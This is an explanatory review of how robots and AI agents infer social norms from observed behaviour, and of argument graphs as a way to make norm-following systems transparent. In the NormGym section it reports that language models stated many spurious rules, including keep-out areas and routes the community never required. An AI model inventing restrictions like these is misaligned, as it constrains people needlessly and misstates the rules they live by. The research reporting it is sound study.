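The simplest method is to count what people do and call a behaviour a norm once it passes a threshold. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier system that worked roughly like this, treating behaviour A as the norm if it was more common than behaviour B in a given context. Suppose the hospital sets a threshold of 90%, and porters without urgent medicine use the service lift on 95% of their trips. The robot then adds "use the service lift" to its list. The list is easy to read, and anyone can check it by counting the trips again. But the robot would also add the porters' habit of taking a shortcut through the east corridor, and a higher threshold wouldn't fix this, because people can follow a habit more regularly than a norm.

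Reprimands help to separate the two. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* describes a program that learns prohibitions from them, with litter in a park as its example. The program logs events and can recognise some of them as sanctions, such as one person shouting at another, before it knows what the sanction is for. It then uses a data-mining technique called association rule mining to look for sequences of events that tend to come before sanctions. It treats these sequences as candidate norms, verifies them before adopting them, and drops norms that no longer hold. In the hospital, the output might be "no linen trolleys in the patient lift", along with the reprimands that support it.

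Obligations are harder to infer from reprimands than prohibitions are, because the reprimand follows something that didn't happen. If a nurse snaps at a porter for not holding a door, the log records only that the porter walked down a corridor and the nurse snapped at him. From that record alone, an observer can't tell which of the many things he didn't do prompted the reprimand.

A reprimand may also express one person's taste. The paper on prohibitions distinguishes personal norms, which rest on an individual's beliefs, from social norms, which a group shares and enforces. If one ward sister hates whistling, the log will contain many reprimands for it, all from her. To tell the two kinds of norm apart, the robot would have to record who objected as well as how often.

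People seem to weigh both breaches and enforcement when judging whether a norm exists. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) compared people's judgements with several models of how they might attribute an action to a personal desire or a shared norm. When people saw someone break a supposed prohibition, they became less confident that it existed. Their confidence rose again if they then saw somebody else enforce it. One model, in which the breach was explained mainly by the actor's desire not to comply, still gave the norm too high a probability.

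### Prohibitions that nobody breaks

If every porter obeys, there are no reprimands from which to infer the norms. Oren and Meneguzzi's *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) uses what people avoid instead. The program identifies the plan an agent is following and compares it with other plans that would reach the same goal. If an alternative plan would have passed through a state that the agent avoided, the program marks that state as potentially prohibited. To find obligations, the program starts with every possible obligation and deletes those that the observed behaviour rules out.

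A porter going to the fourth floor could take either the service lift or the patient lift. He takes the service lift, so using the patient lift goes on the list of potential prohibitions and stays there until somebody does it.

In its simplest form, the method assumes that everybody complies. A single porter who took a linen trolley into the patient lift would remove a real prohibition from the list. The list would also keep many prohibitions that don't exist. If no porter has ever carried linen up the stairs, the robot may conclude that porters mustn't, when they avoid it only because linen is heavy.

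### Thirty trips in the service lift

Cranefield and colleagues wanted a method that could cope with both compliance and violations. They compare each candidate norm with the hypothesis that there are no norms at all, and update the odds with every observation:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if the norm exists ÷ probability if there is no norm)

Suppose the log contains 30 trips without urgent medicine, and the porter took the service lift every time. Assume that porters obey the norm on 98% of trips if it exists, and that they would use the patient lift on 10% of trips if it doesn't, perhaps when it happened to be waiting.

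0.98³⁰ ÷ 0.90³⁰ = 0.545 ÷ 0.042 ≈ 13

The record is about 13 times as likely if there is a norm than if there is none. Whether the robot should believe in the norm also depends on the odds it started with. Cranefield and colleagues used starting odds of 1 to 2 in their experiments, which would become about 6.4 to 1 in favour of the norm. If the robot had started at 1 to 20, the odds would still be slightly against it.

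If a porter had used the patient lift on one of the 30 trips, that breach would have cut the ratio to only 2.4. The ratio also depends on whether anyone objected. The experiments assumed that bystanders notice 99% of violations and sanction 99% of those they notice, and that 1% of steps attract a punishment unrelated to any norm. Under these assumptions, a reprimand after the breach would raise the ratio to about 230, while silence would cut it to about 0.05. Few wards are so strict. If staff noticed half the breaches and spoke up about half of those, a reprimand would raise the ratio to about 61, and silence would lower it only to 1.8.

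The 10% is the most doubtful number in the calculation because it is how often porters would use the patient lift without the norm, which nobody has observed. If they would use it on half their trips, the ratio for the unbroken record would be almost 600 million. If they would use it on only 2% of trips, because it is out of their way, the ratio would be exactly 1 and the 30 trips would be no evidence of a norm.

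Cranefield and colleagues estimate how likely each choice would be without a norm by listing the plans open to each agent, which they treat as equally likely in their examples. This gives 50% for two lifts and also for two corridors, so the porters' use of the shortcut would look like overwhelming evidence of a norm about corridors. The method can give easier plans more weight, as they suggest for future work, but someone has to know what the porters find convenient. A patient who hears that the robot is "99% sure" of a rule should therefore ask what the calculation assumes people would do without one.

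### The trip that never happened

The basic rule about the patient lift is now fairly secure. The exception for urgent medicine could have support too, if the log shows porters taking antibiotics up in the patient lift and nobody minding. Two candidates remain:

- A porter with urgent medicine may take the patient lift unless a stretcher is waiting.
- A porter with urgent medicine may take the patient lift whether or not a stretcher is waiting.

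The two candidates differ only when there is urgent medicine and a stretcher at the same time, and the log has no such trip. Each recorded trip has the same probability under both candidates, so the ratio of those probabilities is 1 for the whole record, and another thousand trips with linen would not change it.

Such gaps are common because the situations are rare. If the two conditions coincide on 5 trips in 1,000, as in the earlier hospital sign example, a log of 100 trips has a 61% chance of containing no such case. The hospital would need to log about 600 trips for a 95% chance of recording at least one, and the porter on that trip might be the one who ignores the rule.

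The robot still has to act when the doors open. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), describe two ways for an agent to act on uncertain beliefs about norms. It can obey every norm whose probability is above a threshold, which makes its behaviour steadier and may suit cases where violations have serious consequences. Or it can draw a set of norms at random according to their probabilities, which promotes exploration. If the stretcher clause has a probability of 50%, a robot that samples would make way for some stretchers and go ahead of others. With a threshold of 60% it would never make way, and with a threshold of 40% it always would. To predict the robot, a visitor needs to know which method and threshold it uses, as well as the norms.

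### How accurate the inferred norms are

Cranefield and colleagues tested their Bayesian method on simulated agents that travelled between points in a network under seven hidden norms. They measured how a learner would behave if it adopted the inferred norms. After 20 observations with occasional violations, about 65% of the learner's plans complied with the true norms, and it accepted about 96% of the plans those norms allowed. Methods that used only sanctions or only avoidance did far worse. They inferred so many prohibitions, or such inaccurate ones, that the learner often had no compliant plan left. The comparison may favour the Bayesian method somewhat, because the hidden norms were written in the language that method uses to express norms.

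The learner in these tests was deliberately cautious and adopted the 18 highest-ranked norms, even if some were less likely than there being no norm at all. At least 11 of the 18 were therefore not among the seven the experimenters had chosen, although some may have been consequences of those seven. This policy is reasonable for avoiding violations, but visitors could not tell from a posted list of the 18 which rules were real and which the robot obeyed only as a precaution.

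### Different norms that fit the same behaviour

Underdetermination means that several norms fit the observed behaviour equally well. The stretcher clause is one example. Cranefield and colleagues describe another, in which an agent can get from a to d only through b or c. A norm that forbids b after a then has the same effect as one that obliges the agent to go to c. In the hospital, "don't take the patient lift" and "take the service lift" are equivalent as long as the two lifts are the only options. If the service lift breaks down, a porter under the prohibition may use the stairs, but a porter under the obligation can't comply.

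More data of the same kind can't distinguish between such norms, so the result depends on the preferences the designer built in. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) makes these preferences unusually easy to see. Its program uses a grammar that can generate arbitrarily complex norms, with a probability attached to each choice, so it doesn't need a finite list of candidates. The program starts with a random norm, replaces part of it with a newly generated piece, and keeps or rejects the change according to how well the result fits the grammar's probabilities and the observations. After repeating this thousands of times, it returns the norms it visited most often, or the one with the highest probability.

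The test used a simulated robot arm that cleared coloured blocks into three zones. In one of the paper's examples, the only green block is square, so a ban on putting green squares in zone 1 is equivalent to a ban on putting any green block there. The grammar starts with a 50% probability that there is no norm, and it gives higher prior probability to general norms than to specific ones and to shorter conditions than to longer ones, so it would select the broader ban. Someone who later had to place a green triangle could not tell from the record that the ban covered triangles because of the grammar rather than the observed behaviour.

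A preference for short rules is sensible in general and makes the result easier to read, but it would settle the hospital's open question the wrong way. "Urgent medicine may use the patient lift" and the same rule with an exception for stretchers both fit the log. A program with this preference would choose the first because it is shorter, and people reading the sign could not tell that the porters had never faced the case the exception covers. The same difficulty arises when a learner produces a graph of arguments or a list of written principles.

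When up to a quarter of the task runs ignored the norm, Cranefield and Dhiman's program could identify the true norm, or an equivalent one, as the most probable. At higher rates, the behaviour was sometimes better explained by there being no norm. Choosing the norms that appeared most often in the search results still led to mostly compliant behaviour, even when those norms were wrong. The standard statistical check showed that the search had not converged. Its results could still suggest a good candidate norm, but an auditor shouldn't treat the frequencies as reliable probabilities.

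### Finding a norm and checking one

Some norms also involve time. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) defines a conditional norm as having a condition, something prohibited or obligatory, and a deadline. For example, once a stretcher arrives, porters might be prohibited from entering the patient lift until the stretcher has left.

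Dell'Anna and colleagues start with traces, which are sequences of recorded states, each labelled according to whether things turned out well. A traffic authority wants no collisions, but it can't simply forbid them, because no driver fully controls whether one occurs. It can instead look for a norm, such as a speed limit, that drivers violated in every trace with a collision and in none without. Dell'Anna and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a norm exists is NP-complete, for both prohibitions and obligations. This means a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. The proof converts a standard logic puzzle into labelled traces, so a method that always found the norm quickly would also solve the puzzle quickly. Finding the smallest change to an existing prohibition that makes it fit the traces is also NP-complete.

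The difficulty comes from the number of possible norms. To specify a norm of this kind, a program must decide for every recorded state whether it belongs to the condition, to the prohibited states and to the deadline. By a rough count, 4 states give 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, which are trivial to search, but 20 give 2⁶⁰, more than a billion billion. The theorem concerns the worst case, and programs can often avoid searching every combination, so the theorem doesn't show that learning norms is hopeless. But it gives designers a reason to use shortcuts, which may miss a norm that fits.

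The result is more encouraging for an auditor, who can test a norm she is given against the traces without having to find it herself. She will learn whether the norm fits, but not whether a different one would fit equally well.

Sometimes no conditional norm fits the observed behaviour. The paper gives two traces that pass through the same states in the same order, except that one stays in the first state for an extra step, and no conditional norm can separate them. If a ward's complaints were all about porters who held the lift doors for two minutes instead of one, and the log recorded only "doors held", the robot could not express the rule behind the complaints however long it watched.

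### One written rule at a pedestrian crossing

Other methods infer hidden constraints from demonstrations by people who respect them. The learner compares what people did with what they could have done to reach the same goal, and treats the options nobody took as possible prohibitions. Sulc (2026), in *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication*, shows how this fails and how little it can take to fix it.

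The experiment simulates cars at a pedestrian crossing with a traffic light. Each car can stay still or advance. The hidden norm allows a car to enter the crossing only when the light is green, no emergency vehicle is around and no pedestrian is closer than three metres. It also forbids stopping on the crossing. The learner uses the behaviour of 300 law-abiding drivers to assign each possible move a degree of permission between 0 and 1. It flags a move as a violation if the value is below 0.5.

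The simulated pedestrians cross only when the cars' light is red. As a result, the demonstrations omit about 81 of the 216 situations in which a car has a move to make, including every case of a green light with a pedestrian nearby. A neural network trained only on the demonstrations learned that green means go, and it never flagged a car that drove onto the crossing on green while somebody was walking across.

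Sulc then added one hand-written rule that forbade being on the crossing while a pedestrian was on it. The rule was correct but incomplete, since it didn't cover a pedestrian one or two metres away. The full model also had a general principle that some move is always permitted. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Model | Violations flagged: pedestrian on crossing | Violations flagged: pedestrian at 1–2 m | Lawful waits flagged | Lawful drivers flagged |
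|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit only moves seen in the demonstrations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Network, demonstrations only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Network, with the rule as a filter afterwards | 100% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Network trained with the rule and the principle | 100% | 29% | 24% | 20% |

With the rule, the learner detected every violation at the crossing that it had previously missed. Training with the rule also had some effect on nearby cases, though the 29% figure varied widely between runs. The principle mattered because no driver in the demonstrations ever waited at a green light, so the filtered network forbade both driving into the pedestrian and waiting for her to cross. The full model inferred that if the car may not go, it must be allowed to stay.

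These results come from a small simulation, and Sulc notes that a simple table of observed moves does just as well in situations close to the demonstrations. The full model did better in unseen situations, but even there it never learned that a driver may wait at green when the pedestrian is farther away. The hidden norm allows this, although no driver did it and neither the rule nor the principle implied it.

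The hospital could repair its robot in much the same way. A ward sister could settle the open question by writing "a stretcher always goes first". The robot's rule would then come partly from the porters and partly from her, and a patient who wanted to object would need to know which part came from whom.

Sulc also points out that a permission keeps the value it had before training if no example or rule ever tests it. A high value can therefore mean either that the evidence supported the move or that there was no evidence at all. If the robot's table gives "urgent medicine, stretcher waiting" a permission of 0.9, the hospital can't tell from the number alone whether any evidence supports it.

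### Fifty arbitrary norms

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about queues and lifts, so a model that behaves well in a hospital may be reproducing a familiar norm rather than learning a local one. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to rule this out with a benchmark built on norms that nobody could guess.

A newcomer enters a simulated place such as a café, a bank or a library, drawn as a grid, with between six and ten agents in it. It has an errand, for example to order at the counter and then leave. The community has a hidden norm, and anyone who breaks it gets a red cross for one step, which everyone can see. There are 50 norms in four families:

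- Access norms (12) limit where agents may go. One requires everybody to leave by the left door.
- Procedure norms (11) limit how or when they may move, for example only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination norms (16) prescribe the shape of a queue, such as a zigzag.
- Allocation norms (11) share out resources. In one of them, agents in orange leave by the left door, those in green by the bottom door and those in blue by the right.

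The newcomer spends 200 steps in the community, during which at least one other agent breaks the norm. At each step, the newcomer writes down what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is. It then uses its final statement, which can no longer change, as a guide on new errands, three in the same place and three in an unfamiliar one. On each errand, the shortest route breaks the norm. Joint success means finishing the errand without a violation, so an agent can't succeed by standing still.

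The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, achieved joint success in 55.3% of tests in the familiar place and 51.3% in the unfamiliar one. In the familiar place, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0%, while none of the smaller open models got above 4%. Opus 5 could do the errands themselves, completing 95.7% of its goals. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its joint success rose from 44.0% to 90.7%. The models could mostly follow these norms once they knew them, but they lacked a good way to discover them.

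Li and colleagues also recruited 50 people, who scored 88.0% when only the best performance on each of 25 norms was counted. This isn't a typical human score, but it shows that the evidence in the simulation was usually enough to infer the norm.

Conventional reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, did poorly even with a million steps of training for each norm. The better of two versions reached 12.7% in the familiar place. The method also produced no statement of the norm for people to read.

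### Learning from one's own mistakes

The models learned mainly from being punished. Their stated beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after they saw others sanctioned, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It then saw other agents make 173 moves that contradicted this rule without being sanctioned, but revised the rule only when it was penalised itself. Most human participants reported relying on others' behaviour, either alone or together with their own violations.

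Part of this difference may come from the set-up. The models' memory covered the last ten steps and up to five older ones with sanctions, and it included whether the newcomer had been sanctioned. A person watching a café can remember a longer stretch of ordinary behaviour. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Its joint success rose from 0% to 13.7% at best, but it still hardly revised its beliefs after watching others.

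This is a concern for a hospital because its robot would have to learn mostly from porters who comply. If it learned mainly from its own violations, it would have to get in the way of some stretchers before it learned to let them pass.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the models mistook habits for norms. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had handled perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit that carried no sanctions, such as pausing after every move. The model's score stayed at 100% on six norms, which suggests that it was doing more than copying. Both failures were on norms about forbidden doors. In one, the model took the pauses as evidence of rules about queuing and right of way and missed the rule about the door.

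### Rules the models added

The models state their norms in plain English, so their statements look like explanations a visitor could use. In an appendix to the benchmark, Li and colleagues split each model's final statement into separate rules and had GPT-5.6 Sol sort them into five groups: correct, partly correct, restating the task, contradicting the true norm, or spurious (with no basis in the norm).

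Claude Opus 5 was the most successful model, but 43% of the rules it wrote were spurious and another 29% restated the task. Only a small fraction were correct or partly correct. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote fewer rules, and 34% of them were at least partly correct. Many of the spurious rules put some area off limits. In one case, Opus 5 correctly described a queue that bends to the left, then added an exit route and several keep-out areas that the community had never required.

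These percentages make the models look worse than they are, because each community had only one true norm. A model that wrote one correct rule and three unnecessary ones would score only 25%. One of the models under test also classified the rules. Li and colleagues asked 30 people to check that model's ratings of whole statements. The participants agreed with about 70% of the ratings, but they didn't check how the model classified individual rules.

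Even so, much of this does not show in the scores for behaviour, because an agent that avoids three areas for no reason can still finish its errand without a violation and count as a success. A person who reads the agent's statement as a guide to the café would avoid the same areas, and might reprimand others for walking through them.

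## Why argument structures are said to make autonomous systems transparent

It can be hard to see why one learned rule overrides another, whatever format the learner uses. Some researchers therefore store a norm as a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which others, and the machine uses this structure to work out what is permitted. They hold that anyone who wants the reason for a decision can then read the same structure the machine used.

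### Arguments and attacks

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced argumentation frameworks in 1995. A framework is a set of arguments and a list of the attacks between them, and it treats each argument as a single unit, whatever its content. Alcaraz recounts that Dung took the idea from an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best."

A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. It defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. The grounded extension is the smallest conflict-free set that contains exactly the arguments it defends. A program can find it as follows:

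1. Accept every argument that has no attackers.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers are now all out.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes, and leave any remaining arguments undecided.

Every framework has exactly one grounded extension, and computing it is fast. On an ordinary laptop processor, Alcaraz's program took about 6 milliseconds for a graph of 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks.

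The hospital robot's rule needs only three arguments:

- N: The robot must leave the patient lift free.
- U: The robot is carrying urgent medicine.
- S: A stretcher is waiting.

U attacks N, and S attacks U. N is always in the graph, while U and S appear only when they are true.

| Situation | Arguments in the graph | Grounded extension | Sentence for a bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| No urgent load | N | N | "The robot is leaving this lift free for patients." |
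| Urgent load | N, U | U | "The robot may take this lift because it is carrying urgent medicine." |
| Urgent load, stretcher waiting | N, U, S | S, N | "The robot has urgent medicine, but it is leaving this lift free because a stretcher is waiting." |

When all three arguments are present, S has no attackers, so the program accepts it. It then rejects U, which leaves N without a live attacker, and accepts N again. If F(X) stands for the arguments that a set X defends, the program starts with the empty set and applies F until the result stops changing:

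F(∅) = {S}
F({S}) = {S, N}
F({S, N}) = {S, N}

The sentence for an urgent load with no stretcher is true, but a bystander who hears it won't learn that the robot gives way to stretchers, because S isn't in the graph when no stretcher is present. To learn the whole norm, she would need the full graph, including arguments that don't currently apply.

The full graph would also show her an answer to a question that the porters' log left open. The log contained no trip with both urgent medicine and a waiting stretcher, so the attack from S on U must have come from a person or from a guess by the learner. The arrow alone wouldn't show her which.

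Two arguments can also attack each other. If the pharmacy insisted that urgent medicine has priority over stretchers, U would attack S as well. With a stretcher waiting, every argument would then have an attacker, so the program would leave all three undecided. The robot still has to do something when the doors open, so the designer needs to add a rule for breaking ties.

### The case in four premises

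The argument for transparency rests on four premises, though researchers rarely set them out together:

1. Norms have exceptions, the exceptions have exceptions of their own, and nobody can list them all in advance.
2. People justify their conduct by giving reasons and answering objections.
3. An argument graph records exactly these relations, since it contains the reasons and the attacks between them.
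4. The machine computes its verdict from the graph.

If all four are true, an explanation taken from the graph would be the decision procedure itself. It would have perfect fidelity, and Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations wouldn't apply. *The Jiminy Advisor*, by Liao, Pardo and colleagues, repeats Fan and Toni's earlier claim that argumentation is better suited than other methods to showing both what a system concluded and how it got there.

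### An ambulance in the park

A park authority can keep vehicles out by putting up bollards. This protects people, and no driver can break the rule. But if someone has a heart attack on the grass, the bollards will also keep the ambulance out. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, use this example to argue that machines in the real world must sometimes break a rule for the sake of what the rule protects. They add that nobody can write all the exceptions into the rule beforehand. For example, birds fly unless they are penguins, or injured, or have their feet set in concrete, and one can always think of another exception.

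Their solution is to label each argument with the value it promotes, such as safety or progress. They call a ranking of values an audience. An attack succeeds for an audience only if the attacker's value ranks at least as high as the value of the argument it attacks. Suppose N promotes patients' access to the lift and U promotes timely treatment. For an audience that ranks treatment at least as high as access, U defeats N and the robot may go in. For an audience that puts access first, the attack fails and the robot stays out. The arguments and arrows are the same in both cases, so an explanation also has to mention the ranking.

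Bench-Capon and Modgil consider a case from British roads, where drivers must by law keep left, in which a parked car blocks the lane. The driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, and so can the driver of an oncoming car, which gives 25 combinations. Continuing or slowing down ends in a collision with the parked car, while stopping is safe but makes no progress. Changing lane works only if the oncoming driver stops, and mounting the pavement puts pedestrians at risk. A driver who puts safety first will therefore stop if a car is coming. If the road is clear, she will change lane, which breaks the rule but serves both values behind it. She can use the same reasoning to decide when to break the rule and how best to break it.

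The first premise is true, but it is also a problem for argument graphs. A graph contains only the arguments somebody put into it, so it is also a finite list of exceptions. If firefighters need the patient lift, a graph containing only N, U and S has no argument that covers this case. Liao, Pardo and colleagues admit that their system handles only the sensitive situations its stakeholders predicted. They reply that legislators don't foresee everything either, and that people can amend a set of norms as they amend the law.

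Bench-Capon and Modgil reply more ambitiously that a machine that represents a rule's purpose can handle cases its designers never considered. This would help, but the machine must still recognise how an action affects each value. Their traffic model records whether an oncoming car can stop safely, but not whether it is an ambulance, so a machine using this model would be no better prepared for the ambulance than the bollards were.

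Someone also has to supply the ranking. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest deriving it from court decisions, or from fables and parables, which people tell to recommend one value over another. They decline to use data mining because a norm mined from data gets its authority from the number of cases that support it. The method therefore finds rules well but is bad at finding exceptions, and in law a single decision by the right court can create an exception. This is a serious objection to learning norms from behaviour, and a reason to let the ward sister rule on stretchers. Alcaraz takes the opposite view and offers an algorithm, ARIA, that learns argument graphs from recorded decisions.

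### A smart speaker with three stakeholders

Others besides the ward sister have a claim to decide what the robot should do, and they may include the manufacturer, lawmakers and the patients. Liao, Pardo and colleagues designed an advisor called Jiminy that takes in such stakeholders' views and recommends what the machine ought to do. The stakeholders can't be on call for every decision, so Jiminy represents each of them with an "avatar", a set of rules written in advance.

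The main example is a smart speaker that has collected information about a grave danger to society. The law's avatar requires the speaker to obey the law. The manufacturer's avatar favours collecting data without permission. A third avatar has two rules that conflict here, one to protect users' privacy and one to report such dangers. Jiminy can look for an agreement at four levels:

1. It evaluates each avatar's arguments separately. In the example, the three reach incompatible conclusions.
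2. It puts all the arguments into one graph. Two acceptable outcomes remain. The speaker either collects the data and reports the danger, or protects privacy.
3. It pools the underlying rules, so that one argument can combine rules from different avatars. This produces a new argument for complying with the GDPR, and the number of acceptable outcomes rises to three.
4. It applies rules that rank the stakeholders in the given context. The law outranks the other two, and a single outcome survives, in which the speaker obeys the law, complies with the GDPR and reports the danger.

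The acceptable outcomes are preferred extensions, which are maximal conflict-free sets of arguments that defend all their members. A graph can have several, so Jiminy may need the ranking to choose among them.

The second premise, about how people justify themselves, fits this design well. Liao, Pardo and colleagues draw on social science research that found people want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and expect to hear one or two causes. A user might ask why the speaker reported her instead of protecting her privacy. Jiminy can find the argument for privacy in the graph and point to the argument that defeats it, the one for obeying the law. If she asks why the argument for privacy doesn't defeat the one for obeying the law, the answer is that the ranking cancelled that attack.

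She would probably ask next why the law outranks her privacy, which the graph doesn't explain. Liao, Pardo and colleagues assume that somebody has supplied the ranking. This weakens the third premise, because the graph records which reason took priority but not always why it should have.

An earlier version of the system has the same difficulty. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, imagine a smart home that detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room and must decide whether to alert the police. The law's argument for alerting them conflicts with the parents' and the manufacturer's arguments against it. The graph has two preferred extensions, one for each choice. The grounded extension doesn't settle the choice, because it contains only arguments that belong to both.

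The designers therefore offer two ways to compare the values behind the two sets of arguments, with legality ranked highest and health lowest. The "democratic" principle requires that for every value on the losing side, the winning side has one at least as important. Legality is on the side of calling the police, so that side wins. The "elitist" principle requires only that the losing side has some value that every value on the winning side equals or outranks. Both sides include health, the lowest value, so each passes the test against the other and they tie. Whether the police are called can thus depend on the choice of principle, which the teenager's parents would never find by following the arrows.

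The defenders' best reply is that, in the later design, Jiminy can stop at the earliest level that resolves the conflict and ranks the stakeholders only if the other levels fail. When a ranking decides the matter, it is written down, and other researchers have built on this to let people challenge individual arguments. A user can object to "the law outranks the household" much more easily than to a few million weights, provided that the explanation she receives mentions the ranking.

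### A judge for a taxi

Jiminy advises a machine but doesn't teach it anything. Alcaraz's thesis, presented in March 2026, uses argument graphs to train a reinforcement-learning agent to seek reward without breaking norms. The architecture is called π-NoCCHIO, with π standing for the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. A component called the judge checks each of the agent's moves in four steps:

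1. It converts the state of the world into simple facts, such as "on the road" or "stopped".
2. Each stakeholder's avatar turns these facts into arguments.
3. For each norm, the judge combines the relevant arguments into one graph and computes the grounded extension. The norm is itself one of the arguments.
4. If the norm is in the extension and the agent hasn't complied with it, the judge sends the agent a signal of −1. Otherwise it sends 0.

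In a worked example, an autonomous taxi has stopped on a city road next to a car park with free spaces. The norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's avatar attacks the norm by arguing that taxis have to let passengers in and out. The law's avatar attacks that exception by arguing that there is somewhere to park nearby. The norm therefore stands, and the judge reports a violation.

The agent uses these signals to keep two estimates for each action a in each state s. Q_R(s, a) is the total reward it expects if it takes the action and then acts as well as it can, and Q_V(s, a) is the corresponding total of violation signals. After each move, it adjusts the reward estimate towards what actually happened:

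Q_R(s, a) ← Q_R(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q_R(s′, a′) − Q_R(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the new state. The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′, α sets how fast the agent learns, and γ sets how much weight future rewards get. The agent updates Q_V in a similar way, using the judge's signals.

The agent considers only the actions with the fewest expected violations and picks the one with the highest expected reward. Suppose a taxi has a customer waiting at the roadside and a parking space further on. Stopping at once has an expected reward of 100 and driving on at 70 km/h has 80, but each would cause one violation. Driving on at 50 km/h has a reward of 60 and at 30 km/h a reward of 40, both without violations, so the taxi drives on at 50 km/h. Alcaraz rejects the simpler method of subtracting a penalty for each violation, because a large enough reward could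 outweigh any penalty.

Alcaraz tested the design on a ten-by-ten grid. The taxi had to pick up a passenger and deliver them to a building without driving on the pavement, speeding or stopping on the road, subject to exceptions. Each agent trained for two million steps, which took about ten minutes.

- In Taxi-A, the strict version of the agent scored 77, against a maximum of 79 for a taxi that commits no violations.
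- In Taxi-B, which removed the time penalty while the taxi was empty and added a reward for picking up a passenger, it reached the maximum of 140.5 without violations.
- In Taxi-C, the speed limit sometimes applied at random even when there was a valid exception, to imitate a human operator stepping in. The agent learned to comply.
- In Taxi-D, a short cut across the pavement offered a higher reward. The strict agent stayed on the road, while a version with a tolerance of one violation took the short cut.

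These results show that an agent can learn to respect norms with exceptions from the judge's signals, at least in a small world. Alcaraz measured rewards and violations, but didn't test whether anyone could understand or predict the taxi.

### The judge isn't the driver

The fourth premise is that the machine computes its verdict from the graph. In π-NoCCHIO this is true of the judge, but the agent chooses the taxi's moves, using its two sets of estimates. The agent doesn't need the avatars once training is over, and Alcaraz recommends removing them before deployment to keep the stakeholders' information private. An explanation of the deployed taxi's moves taken from the graph is post-hoc, because the taxi doesn't use the graph to choose them.

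In Taxi-A, the taxi lost two points because it took a step back instead of picking up its passenger. The exception for taxis didn't apply in the morning, and the agent couldn't tell exactly when the morning would end. The graph shows why an early pick-up would have been a violation, but it doesn't contain the information about time that led the agent to step back.

A graph can also give the wrong impression of what the taxi will do. With a tolerance of one violation, the taxi in Taxi-D drove over the pavement even though the norm against doing so had no exceptions. An operator can also switch a norm on or off, regardless of what the avatars' arguments imply. A passenger who had read the graph would still need to know about the tolerance and the operator's control.

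Defenders reply that the agent keeps its estimate of violations separate from its estimate of reward, so an engineer can check whether it expected to break a norm. They add that after an accident, investigators can reconnect the avatars and find out which norms were in force. Alcaraz claims only that this gives investigators hints about what led the agent to act, but it does establish whether the taxi broke a norm, which is often what a victim most wants to know.

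A more complete reply is to let the graph determine what the machine may do. Liao, Pardo and colleagues describe a version of Jiminy that acts as a governor and blocks any action it doesn't recommend, although a separate planner still chooses among the permitted actions. Alcaraz objects that such a governor needs a lot of computing power during operation and can't learn from the consequences of its advice. It may approve an action that looks lawful but makes a worse violation unavoidable later.

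Alcaraz also warns that open avatars may discourage people from contributing to them. A manufacturer might provide very few arguments to avoid revealing how its product works or what it has agreed with its partners. Full transparency could therefore make the graph less informative for everyone.

The hospital seems better off using the argument graph to decide whether the robot may enter the lift. The decision is simple, the three arguments take almost no time to evaluate, and the hospital has little reason to keep them secret. The robot could still learn its routes and timing by trial and error. A patient who asked why the robot went in would then learn why it was allowed to, though she might not learn why it was there at that moment.

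### What "late" means

Readers of a graph see the names of the arguments, which can mislead them. In the test grid, the taxi may exceed the speed limit if it is "late", unless it is in a city. Most people would take "late" to mean that the passenger is behind schedule, but in the program it means that it is evening and there is a passenger on board. In the worked example, "parking spot near" means that the closest car park is within 40 metres and has at least ten free spaces. A driver who needs only one space might disagree with that definition, but she couldn't tell from the name that this is what it means.

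The graph also doesn't show how the designer chose to handle ties. If two arguments attack each other, π-NoCCHIO applies a ranking of the stakeholders. If the norm is still undecided, the judge treats it as rejected and reports no violation. In the dispute between the pharmacy and the stretcher, this would let the robot into the lift. The graph would look the same if the designer had instead kept the prohibition in force whenever there was doubt.

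Defenders can reply that the definitions are explicit. Each avatar contains "counts-as" rules that specify which facts produce which argument, so an auditor can look up what "late" means. Alcaraz advises designers to avoid long chains of such rules, so that one look-up is usually enough. This works well for auditors, but patients and passengers are unlikely to look anything up, so designers should either choose names that match the definitions or put the definition into the explanation. A passenger told that "the taxi may speed because it is evening and it has a passenger" would hear a strange reason, and might well complain about the rule.

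### Graphs too large to read

A computer can evaluate 2,000 arguments in a few milliseconds, but nobody could follow the 13,000 arrows between them. Even a small graph takes some practice to read, because an argument's effect depends on its position. For example, S supports the prohibition on using the lift indirectly, by removing the argument that attacks the prohibition. In a longer chain, each further attack reverses the result again. Alcaraz concedes that formal dialogues are hard for non-experts to understand when they only want an explanation from a household robot.

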